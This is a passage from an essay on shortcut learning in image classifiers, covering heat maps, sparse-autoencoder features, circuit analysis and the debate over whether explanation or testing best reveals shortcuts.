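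The cut-outs worked best against the square and against backgrounds strongly linked to the label, because removing the surroundings removes those cues. A tint also covers the garment, so the shortcut remains in the cut-out. Roder and Schweighofer's much larger gains from swapping backgrounds fit the same pattern, because the swaps also changed what the network could learn from the training pictures.

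The penalty used in training applied to gradient maps, and these and closely related maps improved most. LIME and other methods that hide parts of the picture showed smaller and less consistent improvements, as one would expect if the training had changed the gradients more than the network's reliance on the background. In one case with the coloured square, a combination of methods made the network more accurate and moved its maps towards the garment, but the maps became worse at predicting which changes to the picture would affect the network's answer. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had.

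A buyer who receives a network with tidy heat maps should therefore ask whether its makers trained it to produce them. If they did, the maps are poor evidence that the network ignores the background, and the buyer would learn more by changing the background and checking whether the network's answers change.

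## Mechanistic analysis of a network's internal features

A mechanistic explanation covers the steps between the image and the network's answer, whereas a heat map locates the evidence in the picture and a concept score estimates the influence of a property that someone has named. It describes the network's internal features, what activates each one, and how they combine to produce the answer. Researchers check this account by changing the features and recording what happens. For the network in the tank story, they might identify a feature that responds to overcast skies, trace its influence on the "tank" score, and show that the network stops answering "tank" when they switch the feature off.

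Explanations this complete are rare. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the parts of a chest X-ray network that produce a shortcut. It notes that researchers have established that medical networks take shortcuts, but not how. It reports no known earlier work that identified the responsible circuit in a medical network of this type.

### Sparse autoencoders

Features are hard to identify by examining single units, because many units respond to several unrelated things. One common explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has units, so it must represent each property as a pattern of activity across many units, and these patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network meant to separate the patterns.

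Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. Just before its final scoring step, the classifier divides a picture into a grid of seven by seven cells and describes each cell by a list *x* of 768 numbers. The autoencoder turns *x* into a longer list *z*, the activities of 8,192 features, and uses *z* to compute a copy of the original list, *x̂*. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make

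mean of (*x̂* − *x*)² + λ × mean of |*z*|

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ, here 0.01, sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could make a good copy by using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Suppose it can copy a cell equally well with one feature at a strength of 1 or with ten features at 0.3 each. The activities add up to 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. Some other versions have no penalty and keep only the few strongest features for each input.

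Training does not name the features, so for each one Sharma collected the 50 cells in the test pictures that activated it most and looked for what they had in common. One feature responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. All eight features that Sharma chose for closer study responded to more than one thing. A feature for rear landing gear, for example, also responded to engines, and its 50 strongest examples all came from Boeing 737s.

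To test a feature, Sharma set its activity to zero, replaced *x* with the *x̂* computed from the changed list, and ran the rest of the classifier. Because *x̂* never matches *x* exactly, Sharma compared the result with the result from an *x̂* computed with every feature left on. As a further control, Sharma switched off random features.

Switching off one of the eight features throughout a picture lowered the score for the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average and never changed the classifier's answer. Blurring the cell that activated the feature most, along with its neighbours, lowered the score by 4.5 and changed the answer in 22 percent of cases. Blurring a comparable area elsewhere in the picture changed the answer in 4.5 percent of cases. The features therefore helped locate the parts of a picture that mattered to the classifier, but no single feature was decisive. Sharma attributes this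 to the classifier spreading its evidence over many features, all of which a blur can weaken at once.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another possible cause of a small effect. When researchers remove one part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, so the removed part can seem less important than it was. Compensation is unlikely to explain much here, because little more than averaging and scoring comes after the features that Sharma removed.

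### From features to an answer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) links features into circuits. Its researchers trained autoencoders on every layer of a vision transformer and estimated how strongly each feature affects the answer through a feature in the next layer. If *u* is the activity of the earlier feature, *d* that of the later one and *m* the score for a label, the importance of the link is

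*I* = (∂*m*/∂*d*) × (∂*d*/∂*u*) × (*u* − *u*′)

where *u*′ is the earlier feature's typical activity. Suppose a graffiti feature is 2 units above its typical level, each unit raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of that raises the label's score by 3. The link then contributes 3 points. Starting from the features that matter most in the last layer, the method works backwards and keeps the strongest links.

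For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit began with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appeared in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. To check such circuits, the researchers set all features outside each circuit to their typical levels. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the circuit's features preserved 94 percent of the label's score, while randomly chosen features preserved 30 percent.

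They also examined seven ImageNet labels for which earlier work had reported shortcuts. For each label, they took one picture containing the known cue and found a feature for that cue in the circuit. The feature for "freight car" drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Switching off one such feature per label lowered overall accuracy only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent. The chance that a picture of the real object scored higher than one with only the misleading cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904. An existing method that analyses all the training pictures for each label reached 0.917. The new method needed only one picture per label, but the researchers already knew which cue to look for.

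### Switching off the background in CLIP

CLIP classifies a picture by turning it into a list of numbers and comparing this with the lists for phrases such as "a photo of a waterbird". Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that the picture's list is a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Most of the direct contribution comes from attention heads in the last four layers. An attention head is a component that gathers information from selected patches of the picture. If *c*₁, *c*₂, … are the contributions and *t* is the list for a phrase, then, leaving aside a final rescaling, the picture's match with the phrase is

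(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + …) · *t* = *c*₁ · *t* + *c*₂ · *t* + …

so each part has its own share of the score.

These contributions can be compared with text, so a program could describe each head by choosing, from 3,498 sentences, those that accounted for most of the variation in its output. The sentences chosen for one head included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", so that head seemed to do counting. Other heads specialised in colours, letters or places.

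Gandelsman and colleagues then tried to make CLIP ignore the background in Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land and water. Without retraining the model, they picked out the attention heads for places by hand and replaced each one's output with its average over many pictures. This keeps the head's usual contribution to the score but removes what it adds about the particular picture.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did something similar with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features reproduce part of a network's computation rather than its activity. They found which features mattered for training pictures with water backgrounds and which mattered for those with land backgrounds. They assumed that the features common to both groups concerned the bird, and switched off the others. The table shows accuracy before and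 after these changes, and the effect of removing randomly chosen parts. The first three rows give accuracy in the worst of the four groups, and the last row gives accuracy for waterbirds on land.

| Version of CLIP | Unchanged | Random parts removed | Background parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L-14 (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
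| ViT-H-14 (Gandelsman and colleagues) | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |
| ViT-B-32 (Chen and colleagues) | 48% | 22% | 71% |

In both studies, the researchers knew the shortcut beforehand, because Waterbirds was built to test reliance on backgrounds. The results are still good evidence that the chosen parts carried information about the background, at least in two of the four networks. The evidence is weaker for the other two. In ViT-B-16, removing random heads produced more than half the improvement that removing the background heads did, although this is a strict comparison because it uses the best of five random trials. In ViT-H-14, the largest network, removing the background heads helped by only 6 points.

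Chen and colleagues report results only for birds on land, where accuracy on landbirds fell from 98 to 95 percent. Switching off the features may have made the network more likely to output "waterbird" regardless of the background, which would also improve its accuracy on waterbirds on land. Only results for landbirds on water could rule this out. The results of Gandelsman and colleagues are less open to this objection because they measure performance on the worst of all four groups.

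Accuracy also depends on the choice of method. When Chen and colleagues selected features in the same way using two kinds of sparse autoencoder, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose only to 53 percent with one and 56 percent with the other.

### Cues that nobody had specified

Revealing a shortcut that the researchers did not have in mind is a stronger test of internal analysis. The best example is SemanticLens, described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). For each unit in a network, SemanticLens collects the pieces of images that activate it most, runs them through a version of CLIP and averages the resulting lists of numbers. A user can then search the units by typing a word. The program also lists units that influence an answer but match none of the user's expected descriptions, which is more useful for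 finding something unexpected.

When researchers examined the label "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they found three units that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three cues appear alongside oxen in the ImageNet photographs. Nobody had specified these cues in advance, but a person had to look at the pictures to recognise them.

Dreyer and colleagues then tested people, palm trees and carts (another background cue they had found) using generated pictures without an ox. Real photographs of an ox scored higher for "ox" than pictures with only one of the cues more than 98 percent of the time, but higher than pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees only 91 percent of the time. "Ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures that combined the cues. The network therefore relied on the cues to some extent, and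 they had more effect together than separately, as the scene and the object did in UrbanCars.

Switching off the units responsible for a shortcut may not remove it. Dreyer and colleagues also examined a skin-cancer network for artefacts that earlier studies had reported, including rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They switched off 40 of the 512 units in the second-last layer, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Tinting the pictures red still lowered its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20 percent. Only retraining the network on pictures with artefacts added at random greatly reduced the sensitivity.

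*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It reports that shortcuts in vision networks are spread across layers. Earlier layers mostly help encode the misleading cue, while later ones lose information about the intended cue. Switching off units near the end cannot restore information the network has already lost.

Chen and colleagues tried to automate the search for unknown cues. For a given label, their program looks for features that strongly influence the classifier's answer but are rarely active in pictures of the object. It found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier work had already reported both cues, but the program found them without being given that information.

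The program would have failed on the original tank photographs, because it classifies a feature that is both influential and common as a genuine cause, and every picture with a tank also had cloud. Chen and colleagues partly guard against this by combining pictures of the object from three collections, but this helps only if the misleading cue is less common in the other two.

To handle data in which the cue always matches the label, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, changed how the network learns. They calculated how much the network's score depends on the internal direction that represents an unwanted property, and added the square of this dependence to the training error. They report that worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling in all three of their training set-ups on a version of Waterbirds where the background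 always matched the bird. But they had to name the background as unwanted. For a collection of chest X-rays, they instead used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading features automatically, and they again report that worst-group accuracy reached its ceiling.

This kind of training may also make the measure of its success unreliable, much as training a network to produce better heat maps can improve the maps more than the network. Fel and colleagues found that some methods of removing the background left information that a linear detector missed but a quadratic one recovered. For example, a unit's activity might be +1 or −1 equally often for land, and +3 or −3 equally often for water. Comparing averages doesn't distinguish the two, since both are zero, but the squared activity is always 1 for land and 9 for water.

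It is also uncertain how well this carries over to subtler cues. According to *EXPOSE* (2026), a study of microscope images of tissue, it is unclear whether shortcuts specific to one source of images appear as identifiable features, and whether suppressing them makes a network more reliable on images from other sources.

### Are the features real?

Sparse autoencoders always produce a list of features, so a list alone is weak evidence about the network. The list may also depend on chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. An auditor might therefore find a feature for grass with one random seed but not with another.

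Hu and colleagues cite evidence that groups of features can be more stable than single ones. One autoencoder might have separate features for grass and sky, while another has features for their sum and difference. Both pairs describe the same two-dimensional set of activities, so switching off both features has the same effect in either autoencoder, but switching off only one does not. This suggests testing groups of related features and repeating the analysis with several random seeds.

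Better training might also help. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a method designed to make features more stable, and tests it by removing features for a misleading property, such as gender, from a classifier meant to predict something else, such as a person's profession. In one of two language models, the method beat ordinary training at every level of sparsity. This result is encouraging but provides little evidence about vision models.

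Features may also look meaningful by accident, which a comparison with random directions can test. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features that respond to a whole category of ImageNet labels, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing else. Among 491,520 autoencoder features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, 479 covered a category almost perfectly. Only 6 of the same number of random directions did so, and none of the network's own 61,440 units did. The features are clearly not random. Only about one in a thousand matched a category, but a feature can be meaningful without covering a whole category.

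*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders recovered known visual concepts without labels and outperformed several simpler methods on almost every measure. The paper presents this as validation of the tool and claims no new discoveries.

Olson and colleagues also argue that these features help classifiers cope with new kinds of pictures, but their results are mixed. Using autoencoder features instead of DINOv2's output raised accuracy from 62.2 to 63.4 percent on sketches but lowered it from 75.2 to 66.3 percent on paintings, cartoons and other artistic images. When they made the same substitution with a ResNet, accuracy fell on all the new kinds of pictures they tested.

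### Labels and leftovers

People usually label a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most, so the label may not fit weaker responses. The SemanticLens paper may contain an example. It describes unit 179 of a layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and elsewhere gives the same number for the unit that responds to Indian people. Unless one of the numbers is a misprint, the unit responds to both.

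Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested feature labels by using them to predict feature activity. A language model read captions for the parts of five pictures that strongly activated a feature and proposed a label. It then used the label to predict the feature's activity in each part of ten more pictures, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the label is no help.

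The researchers evaluated 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image dataset. The autoencoders accounted for 89 to 99 percent of the variance in the networks' activity, but the average score for their labels ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that people can understand the features. Other standard measures of interpretability were inconsistent with these scores and with each other.

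The test itself may explain some of the low scores, since captions leave out visual detail and the language model makes mistakes. In a small survey using two features, the test's scores correlated with people's at 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Some of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse. In one type, about half of the features were active at once, while the type with fewer than 1 percent active had the highest scores overall, from 0.28 to 0.43. But the test was fairly easy in one respect, because half of the pictures came from the feature's strongest examples.

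People do find these features easier to interpret than ordinary units, at least when judging them by their strongest examples. In the study that produced the Granny Smith circuit, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated displays of those examples without knowing which showed features and which showed units, and they preferred the features in every layer. But a feature can look coherent in such a display even if its label predicts the rest of its activity poorly. The weaker responses matter to an auditor too, because a feature labelled "wheel" that also responds faintly to mud could conceal a shortcut.

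A shortcut could also be in the part of a network's activity that an autoencoder fails to copy. Sharma's autoencoder accounted for 99.8 percent of the variance, but how much a quantity varies may have little to do with its effect on the classifier's answer. Suppose a sensor trace has a standard deviation of 0.3 and another quantity, which varies independently, has a standard deviation of 10. The trace makes up less than 0.1 percent of their total variance. But if the network multiplies the trace by 10 and the other quantity by 0.1, their effects on the score have standard deviations of 3 and 1. An autoencoder could therefore omit the quantity with the larger effect and still account for more than 99.9 percent of the variance. An engineer can check for this by running the classifier on the copy and comparing its answers with the original ones, preferably on pictures where the suspected cues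 conflict.

Other methods leave out different parts of the computation. Gandelsman and colleagues analysed only direct contributions to CLIP's output and found no clear role for some attention heads. Chen and colleagues used transcoders that mainly capture the layers between the attention heads and reflect attention only indirectly. The method that found the Granny Smith circuit includes an error term for whatever its autoencoders miss, and this term appears in one of its published circuits.

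### What a complete mechanism would leave open

Even a complete and correct account of a network's mechanism would not settle whether a cue is legitimate, because that also depends on where the network will be used. If an engineer knows that a tank detector adds 3 points for a tank's shape and 2 for grass, and reports a tank at 4 points or more, the engineer can work out without testing it that it will detect tanks on grass, miss tanks on sand and report nothing in empty fields. Relying on grass does no harm if the detector will only ever watch a grassy training ground, but it will cause the detector to miss tanks if the army takes it to a desert.

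Hu and colleagues argue that when researchers use networks to study nature, a mechanism inside a network can suggest a hypothesis about the world, but testing it takes evidence from outside the network. Methods that search for shortcuts also need outside information. Dreyer and colleagues wrote the lists of valid and spurious properties themselves, and Chen and colleagues used other image collections to judge how often a cue really accompanies an object.

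The ox classifier shows how hard it can be to judge whether a cue is spurious. Dreyer and colleagues counted carts among the spurious cues, which seems right if the classifier must recognise the animal in any setting. But an ox is usually a castrated bull trained for work, and a cart in the photograph may be the best evidence that the animal is an ox rather than another kind of cattle. A farmer who wants to count cattle and a historian sorting pictures of draught animals could agree on every feature in the circuit and still disagree about whether the network has a fault.

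## The argument that only explanation can reveal shortcuts

Fraser drew from the tank story the moral that the danger lies in networks nobody can analyse. In its strongest form, this is the view that testing can never replace an understanding of how a network reaches its answers. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.
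2. The conditions in which people use a classifier will differ from those in which they collected its data, in ways that nobody can list beforehand.
3. A test covers only conditions that somebody thought of.
4. A person who knows a network's mechanism can tell what it will do in conditions that nobody has tested.
5. Therefore, only an explanation of the mechanism gives grounds for trusting a network.

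Premise 1 is true of data like the original tank photographs, though less so when the held-out pictures include some conflict images. It also concerns only one kind of test, and a tester can run others. The other three premises are more disputable.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A system can fail under quite ordinary conditions. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes how Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down in the middle of the highway. An engineer who listed conditions such as rain, fog and snow in advance could easily have left out the full moon.

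The problem is older than neural networks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions a Soviet programme in the Second World War that trained dogs to attack tanks. It failed partly because the dogs had trained on Russian tanks and sought these out instead of the German ones, apparently recognising the fuel.

Conditions can also change in the place where a classifier is used. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a program that judges the severity of a patient's cancer. Some patients live in a postcode with a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear the program rightly leans towards the more serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the program still treats the postcode as a warning, so a cue that was good evidence has become a shortcut.

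### How far varied data helps

Engineers may not need a complete list of conditions if their training pictures vary enough. Branwen, writing about the networks of 2017, argues on these grounds that biased data is a real problem but the tank story exaggerates it.

Several of Branwen's reasons concern routine steps in training. Engineers often standardise the pixel values of their pictures, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness. If three pixels have the values 20, 30 and 40 in a dim picture and 120, 130 and 140 in a bright one, subtracting each picture's own average turns both sets into −10, 0 and 10. (Engineers also commonly subtract the average of the whole collection instead, which would leave the bright picture brighter.) They also train on copies of each picture that have been shifted, cropped, tinted, brightened or darkened, so that brightness is no longer reliably correlated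 with the label.

Engineers now usually adapt a network that has already learned to sort more than a million pictures, by many photographers, into a thousand categories, rather than train one from scratch on 200 photographs. Branwen argues that a shortcut is unlikely to work for many categories at once, so this earlier training favours more general rules. The military would also want to know where in the picture the tank is, and a network that measured only brightness could not locate it.

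Branwen also argues that if biased data often made classifiers useless in practice, people could cite plenty of real cases and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction. Branwen describes a 2011 experiment by Torralba and Efros in which the accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs fell from 57 to 36 percent on another. None of the classifiers they moved between collections fell to nearly zero accuracy, so all of them had learned something that carried over.

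This argument is convincing for brightness but less so for other cues. Random changes of brightness protect a network because somebody anticipated that cue, but none of the routine alterations that Branwen lists replaces the background or removes a watermark. Networks trained on ImageNet learned to associate a watermark with cartons despite the variety of its pictures. One of Branwen's own examples is also evidence against the claim that earlier training protects a network. In a competition to classify fish photographed on boats, an entrant adapted a network that had been trained on ImageNet. It seemed to solve the problem almost at once, then failed on the competition's validation pictures, apparently because it had used the boat to identify the fish. Since 2017, researchers have also documented many of the real cases that Branwen found lacking, such as radar classifiers that did badly on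 new scenes partly because of the background.

Branwen also suggests that the problem tends to correct itself in a system that people keep using and retraining, because each error becomes a new training example. This works only if somebody finds out about the error. In the postcode example, a surgeon may remove a tumour that would never have threatened the patient's health, and nothing afterwards shows that the operation was unnecessary.

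Premise 2 is therefore true if it means that any list will leave something out. How often the omission matters depends on the training data and on how much the conditions of use differ from it.

### Finding the image that reveals a shortcut

Premise 3 is true of intervention tests, because somebody must name a cue before changing it, but not of tests on pictures sampled at random from the place where people will use the classifier. Those pictures show whatever is there, including conditions that nobody has named. With 300 of them, the chance of missing a failure that affects one image in a hundred is only about 5 percent, by the same arithmetic that Kanal's group used for false alarms. Similarly, a trial with a captured German tank could have exposed the fault in the dogs' training without anyone suspecting the fuel.

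Premise 3 also faces a more general objection. Let *g*(*x*) be the right answer for image *x*, *f*(*x*) the classifier's answer, and *U* the set of images the classifier will meet in use. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every image in *U*, then reliance on the wrong cue causes no errors there. Otherwise, *U* contains at least one image where *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and a tester who shows the classifier that image and knows the right answer will see the error. In principle, therefore, testing can expose any shortcut that causes errors in use.

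It is hard to find an image that exposes a shortcut. Even if images were only 64 pixels square and every pixel were black or white, there would be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ (about 10¹²³³) possible images. Random sampling from real use avoids most of these but is slow to find rare failures. If one image in 10,000 makes the classifier fail, a tester needs about 30,000 images to reduce the risk of missing the problem to 5 percent, and must know the right answer for each. Testers also can't sample future cases, which may differ from current ones. Testing the cancer program while the factory was open would not have revealed any problem with its use of the postcode.

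A failed test may also leave the cause of the failure unknown, as it did when the camera-trap network misidentified animals at new sites. Knowing that a classifier fails may be enough to decide whether to use it, but repairing it usually requires some idea of the cause.

Buijsman reports a related argument by Krishnan (2020) that people can detect discrimination without explaining a model, by comparing its results for different groups. The same method can detect shortcuts, as when radiologists compared collapsed lungs with and without chest drains, but somebody first had to notice the drains and label them. Premise 3 still holds to the extent that testers have to choose where to look when the conditions are rare, lie in the future or lack known answers. Knowing the mechanism would have a clear advantage if it let them work out what happens in such conditions.

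### Models that people can read

The best support for premise 4 comes from models simple enough to read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) recommends such models instead of black boxes with explanations added afterwards. One of its example models predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

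A program found these rules by making the following sum as small as possible:

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the resulting model is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use and that requires more than 130 pieces of information. Anyone can work out the model's answer for any person without running it. If one of its rules used an irrelevant cue, a reader would see it.

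Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, which don't come with ready-made inputs such as age or earlier offences, but thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. One approach Rudin suggests for complex subjects is a model that bases its answers on similar past cases. Such a model might show that it answered "tank" because part of the picture resembled part of an earlier tank photograph. A person would still have to judge whether the matching part was the tank's tracks or the surrounding mud.

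Rudin overstates the case in one example. A network for chest X-rays had learned to respond to the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". But by Rudin's own account, the researchers noticed it in their network. Having an explanation also does not guarantee that people will notice a fault. In the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations alone did not lead people to conclusively reject faulty classifiers.

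### Explanations of networks

Rudin also criticizes explanations added to a finished network. An explanation that matched the network perfectly would be equivalent to it and could replace it, Rudin argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that predicts every answer correctly can be misleading about how the network reached those answers. Suppose a program predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation that mentions only race could match most of the program's answers, even though the program never uses race. Heat maps are faithful in a different sense, but they don't show how the network uses the region they highlight. Rudin shows maps of one photograph in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute".

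Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, raise a different objection. Suppose a program *P* produces a heat map to explain a network *A*. The user understands *P* no better than *A*, so if opacity is a reason to distrust *A*, it is also a reason to distrust *P*. Explaining *P* with another program would only repeat the problem.

This regress is less serious than they suggest, because a tester can check *P* without understanding how it works. If *P* highlights a hospital tag, the tester can remove the tag and see whether *A*'s answer changes. But then the reason to trust the explanation is an intervention test, which is the kind of evidence that premise 4 was supposed to make unnecessary.

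Mechanistic explanations also depend on interventions, and Hu and colleagues point out that several accounts of a component's role may fit the same result. In their example, temporarily silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs its singing, but the bird recovers if the region is permanently destroyed. The region seemed essential in the first experiment partly because silencing it also disturbed other parts of the brain. Similarly, if a network stops labeling images "tank" when an engineer switches off a feature, the feature may represent tanks, or switching it off may have disrupted something else. More interventions can separate these possibilities, but the engineer can run them only on the images they have.

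Somebody must also recognise what the explanation shows. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports the view of Ghassemi and co-authors (2021) that explanations can help people assess a medical system in general but not its answer for an individual patient. In a single case, users often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and have to rely on unwarranted intuition.

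Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor cannot tell whether the network has recognised the kidney or is responding to something else in the same place. But if an explanation of a prediction from medical records highlights the patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that means and can judge whether it is relevant. Their reply is reasonable, but the problem remains for image classifiers.

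### Using a known mechanism in a new place

A correct account of how a network works on the available images has one great advantage over testing, because an engineer can use it to predict how the network will handle new combinations of familiar cues. Anyone who knew how many votes each cue had in Alavi's model could predict, without a test, which combinations of misleading cues would make the classifier fail. The same would be true with twenty cues, which have far more combinations than anyone would test separately. This is the strongest case for premise 4.

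It is harder to predict what the network will do with something that none of the available images contain. Philosophers of science call this general difficulty the problem of extrapolation. A researcher who knows how a drug works in rats can predict its effect in people only if the relevant steps are the same in people. Checking this requires evidence from people, and complete evidence from people would make the rat study unnecessary. One answer is that the researcher needs to compare only the steps likely to differ. Knowing the mechanism then reduces the number of tests needed in people, but some are still necessary.

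A network is easier to extrapolate from than a rat in one respect, because exactly the same program runs in the new place. But an engineer's account of it is a summary based on particular images, and the summary may omit parts that those images never activated. Suppose that *s* measures how much white there is in a picture and that one unit's output is

max(0, *s* − 10)

The unit outputs zero until *s* exceeds 10. If *s* never exceeds 8 in the available pictures, the unit is never active on them, so switching it off changes nothing and a method that looks for active features will not list it. In a snowy landscape where *s* reaches 15, the unit outputs 5, which could be enough to change the answer. Such a unit might be left over from earlier training on other pictures. An engineer who studied every connection could find it, but networks have millions of connections, and the methods researchers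 now use start from the network's activity on images they have collected.

The relation between a cue and the right answer may also change. An engineer who understood the cancer program perfectly, including the weight it gives to the postcode, would still need to know that the factory had closed to see that this weight had become a mistake. Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification. Someone who understands a network's mechanism can predict what it will do in new conditions only if they know enough about those conditions, and can predict whether its answer will be right only if they also know how the cues relate to the right answer there.

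### Trusting a record of success

If the argument is right, only an explanation gives grounds for trust. Its critics usually point to medicine. According to Buijsman, the philosopher Alex London (2019) holds that accuracy should take priority over explanation where people know little about the underlying causes. Doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they work, so London sees no reason to hold computers to a higher standard. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would harm patients whose diseases it missed.

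Durán and Jongsma defend a similar view, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe a program's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of the way somebody built it
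- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts.

This standard is much more demanding than held-out accuracy. Buijsman illustrates the difference with a program that rates people's criminality from their faces. It might score well on a technical test, but it would fail Durán and Jongsma's standard because experts do not regard the shape of a face as a reliable sign of criminality.

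Shortcuts are a difficult case for this theory because they are reliable under some conditions and unreliable under others. The radar classifiers performed very well until the scene changed. Véliz and colleagues make the same criticism with their postcode example, arguing that reliability in one place and at one time may not last. They add that only randomised trials, and not the evidence Durán and Jongsma list, would reveal that the program was leading doctors to treat patients unnecessarily. But a randomised trial is itself a test, so the example supports testing again with better methods more strongly than it supports explanation.

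Véliz and colleagues also point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency, meaning some account of the program's inner workings. Durán and Jongsma state that their approach does not require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a program is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), they describe their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency that leaves room for further kinds of evidence. Their position is most consistent if an explanation can serve as such evidence but is not essential.

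The comparison with medicine has limits too. Doctors used aspirin long before anyone understood how it works, but Véliz and colleagues observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many programs change as they receive new data. Cinà and colleagues note that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because hospitals want people who understand how such machines can fail. These are reasons to keep checking a program and to train its users, but they do not show that a program must be explained before anyone may rely on it.

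Buijsman also objects that accuracy alone does not secure good results when a person makes the final decision. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews on their own were right 55.5 percent of the time. Others saw the answers of a program that was right 86 percent of the time, but they were right only 53.9 percent of the time, because they mostly kept their first answer when the program disagreed. This is a reason to want explanations that help people decide when to follow a program, though Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fail to do this. The problem also has little to do with shortcuts, since people could ignore a program even if it used the right cues.

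### Which decisions need an explanation

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, questions whether we should demand explanations from the classifier itself. We expect people to explain only the decisions that call for an explanation, such as refusing someone a loan. Robbins would apply the same rule to computers, so a program that makes harmless decisions need not be explainable, but people should not use an opaque program for a decision that requires an explanation.

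Robbins's main argument is also an objection to premise 4. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The first half of this argument is right, as the dispute over the ox classifier's carts illustrates, but the second half does not follow for images. A radiologist can recognise that a hospital's printed marker is irrelevant to pneumonia without being able to write a rule that finds pneumonia in pixels. People can often tell that a reason is bad without knowing all the good ones. An explanation that reveals the marker is therefore useful even when nobody could have programmed the classifier by hand.

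### A weaker conclusion

The premises support the more modest conclusion that researchers can use explanations to identify suspicious cues and tests to determine whether the network relies on them. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between thorough evaluation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because developers can have both. Because clinical trials are slow and expensive, the researchers propose using explanations beforehand to discard models that make no medical sense. Rudin describes a similar experience with New York City's electrical grid, where a team tried to predict failures. On a fixed set of data, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose, and correcting these brought significant improvements.

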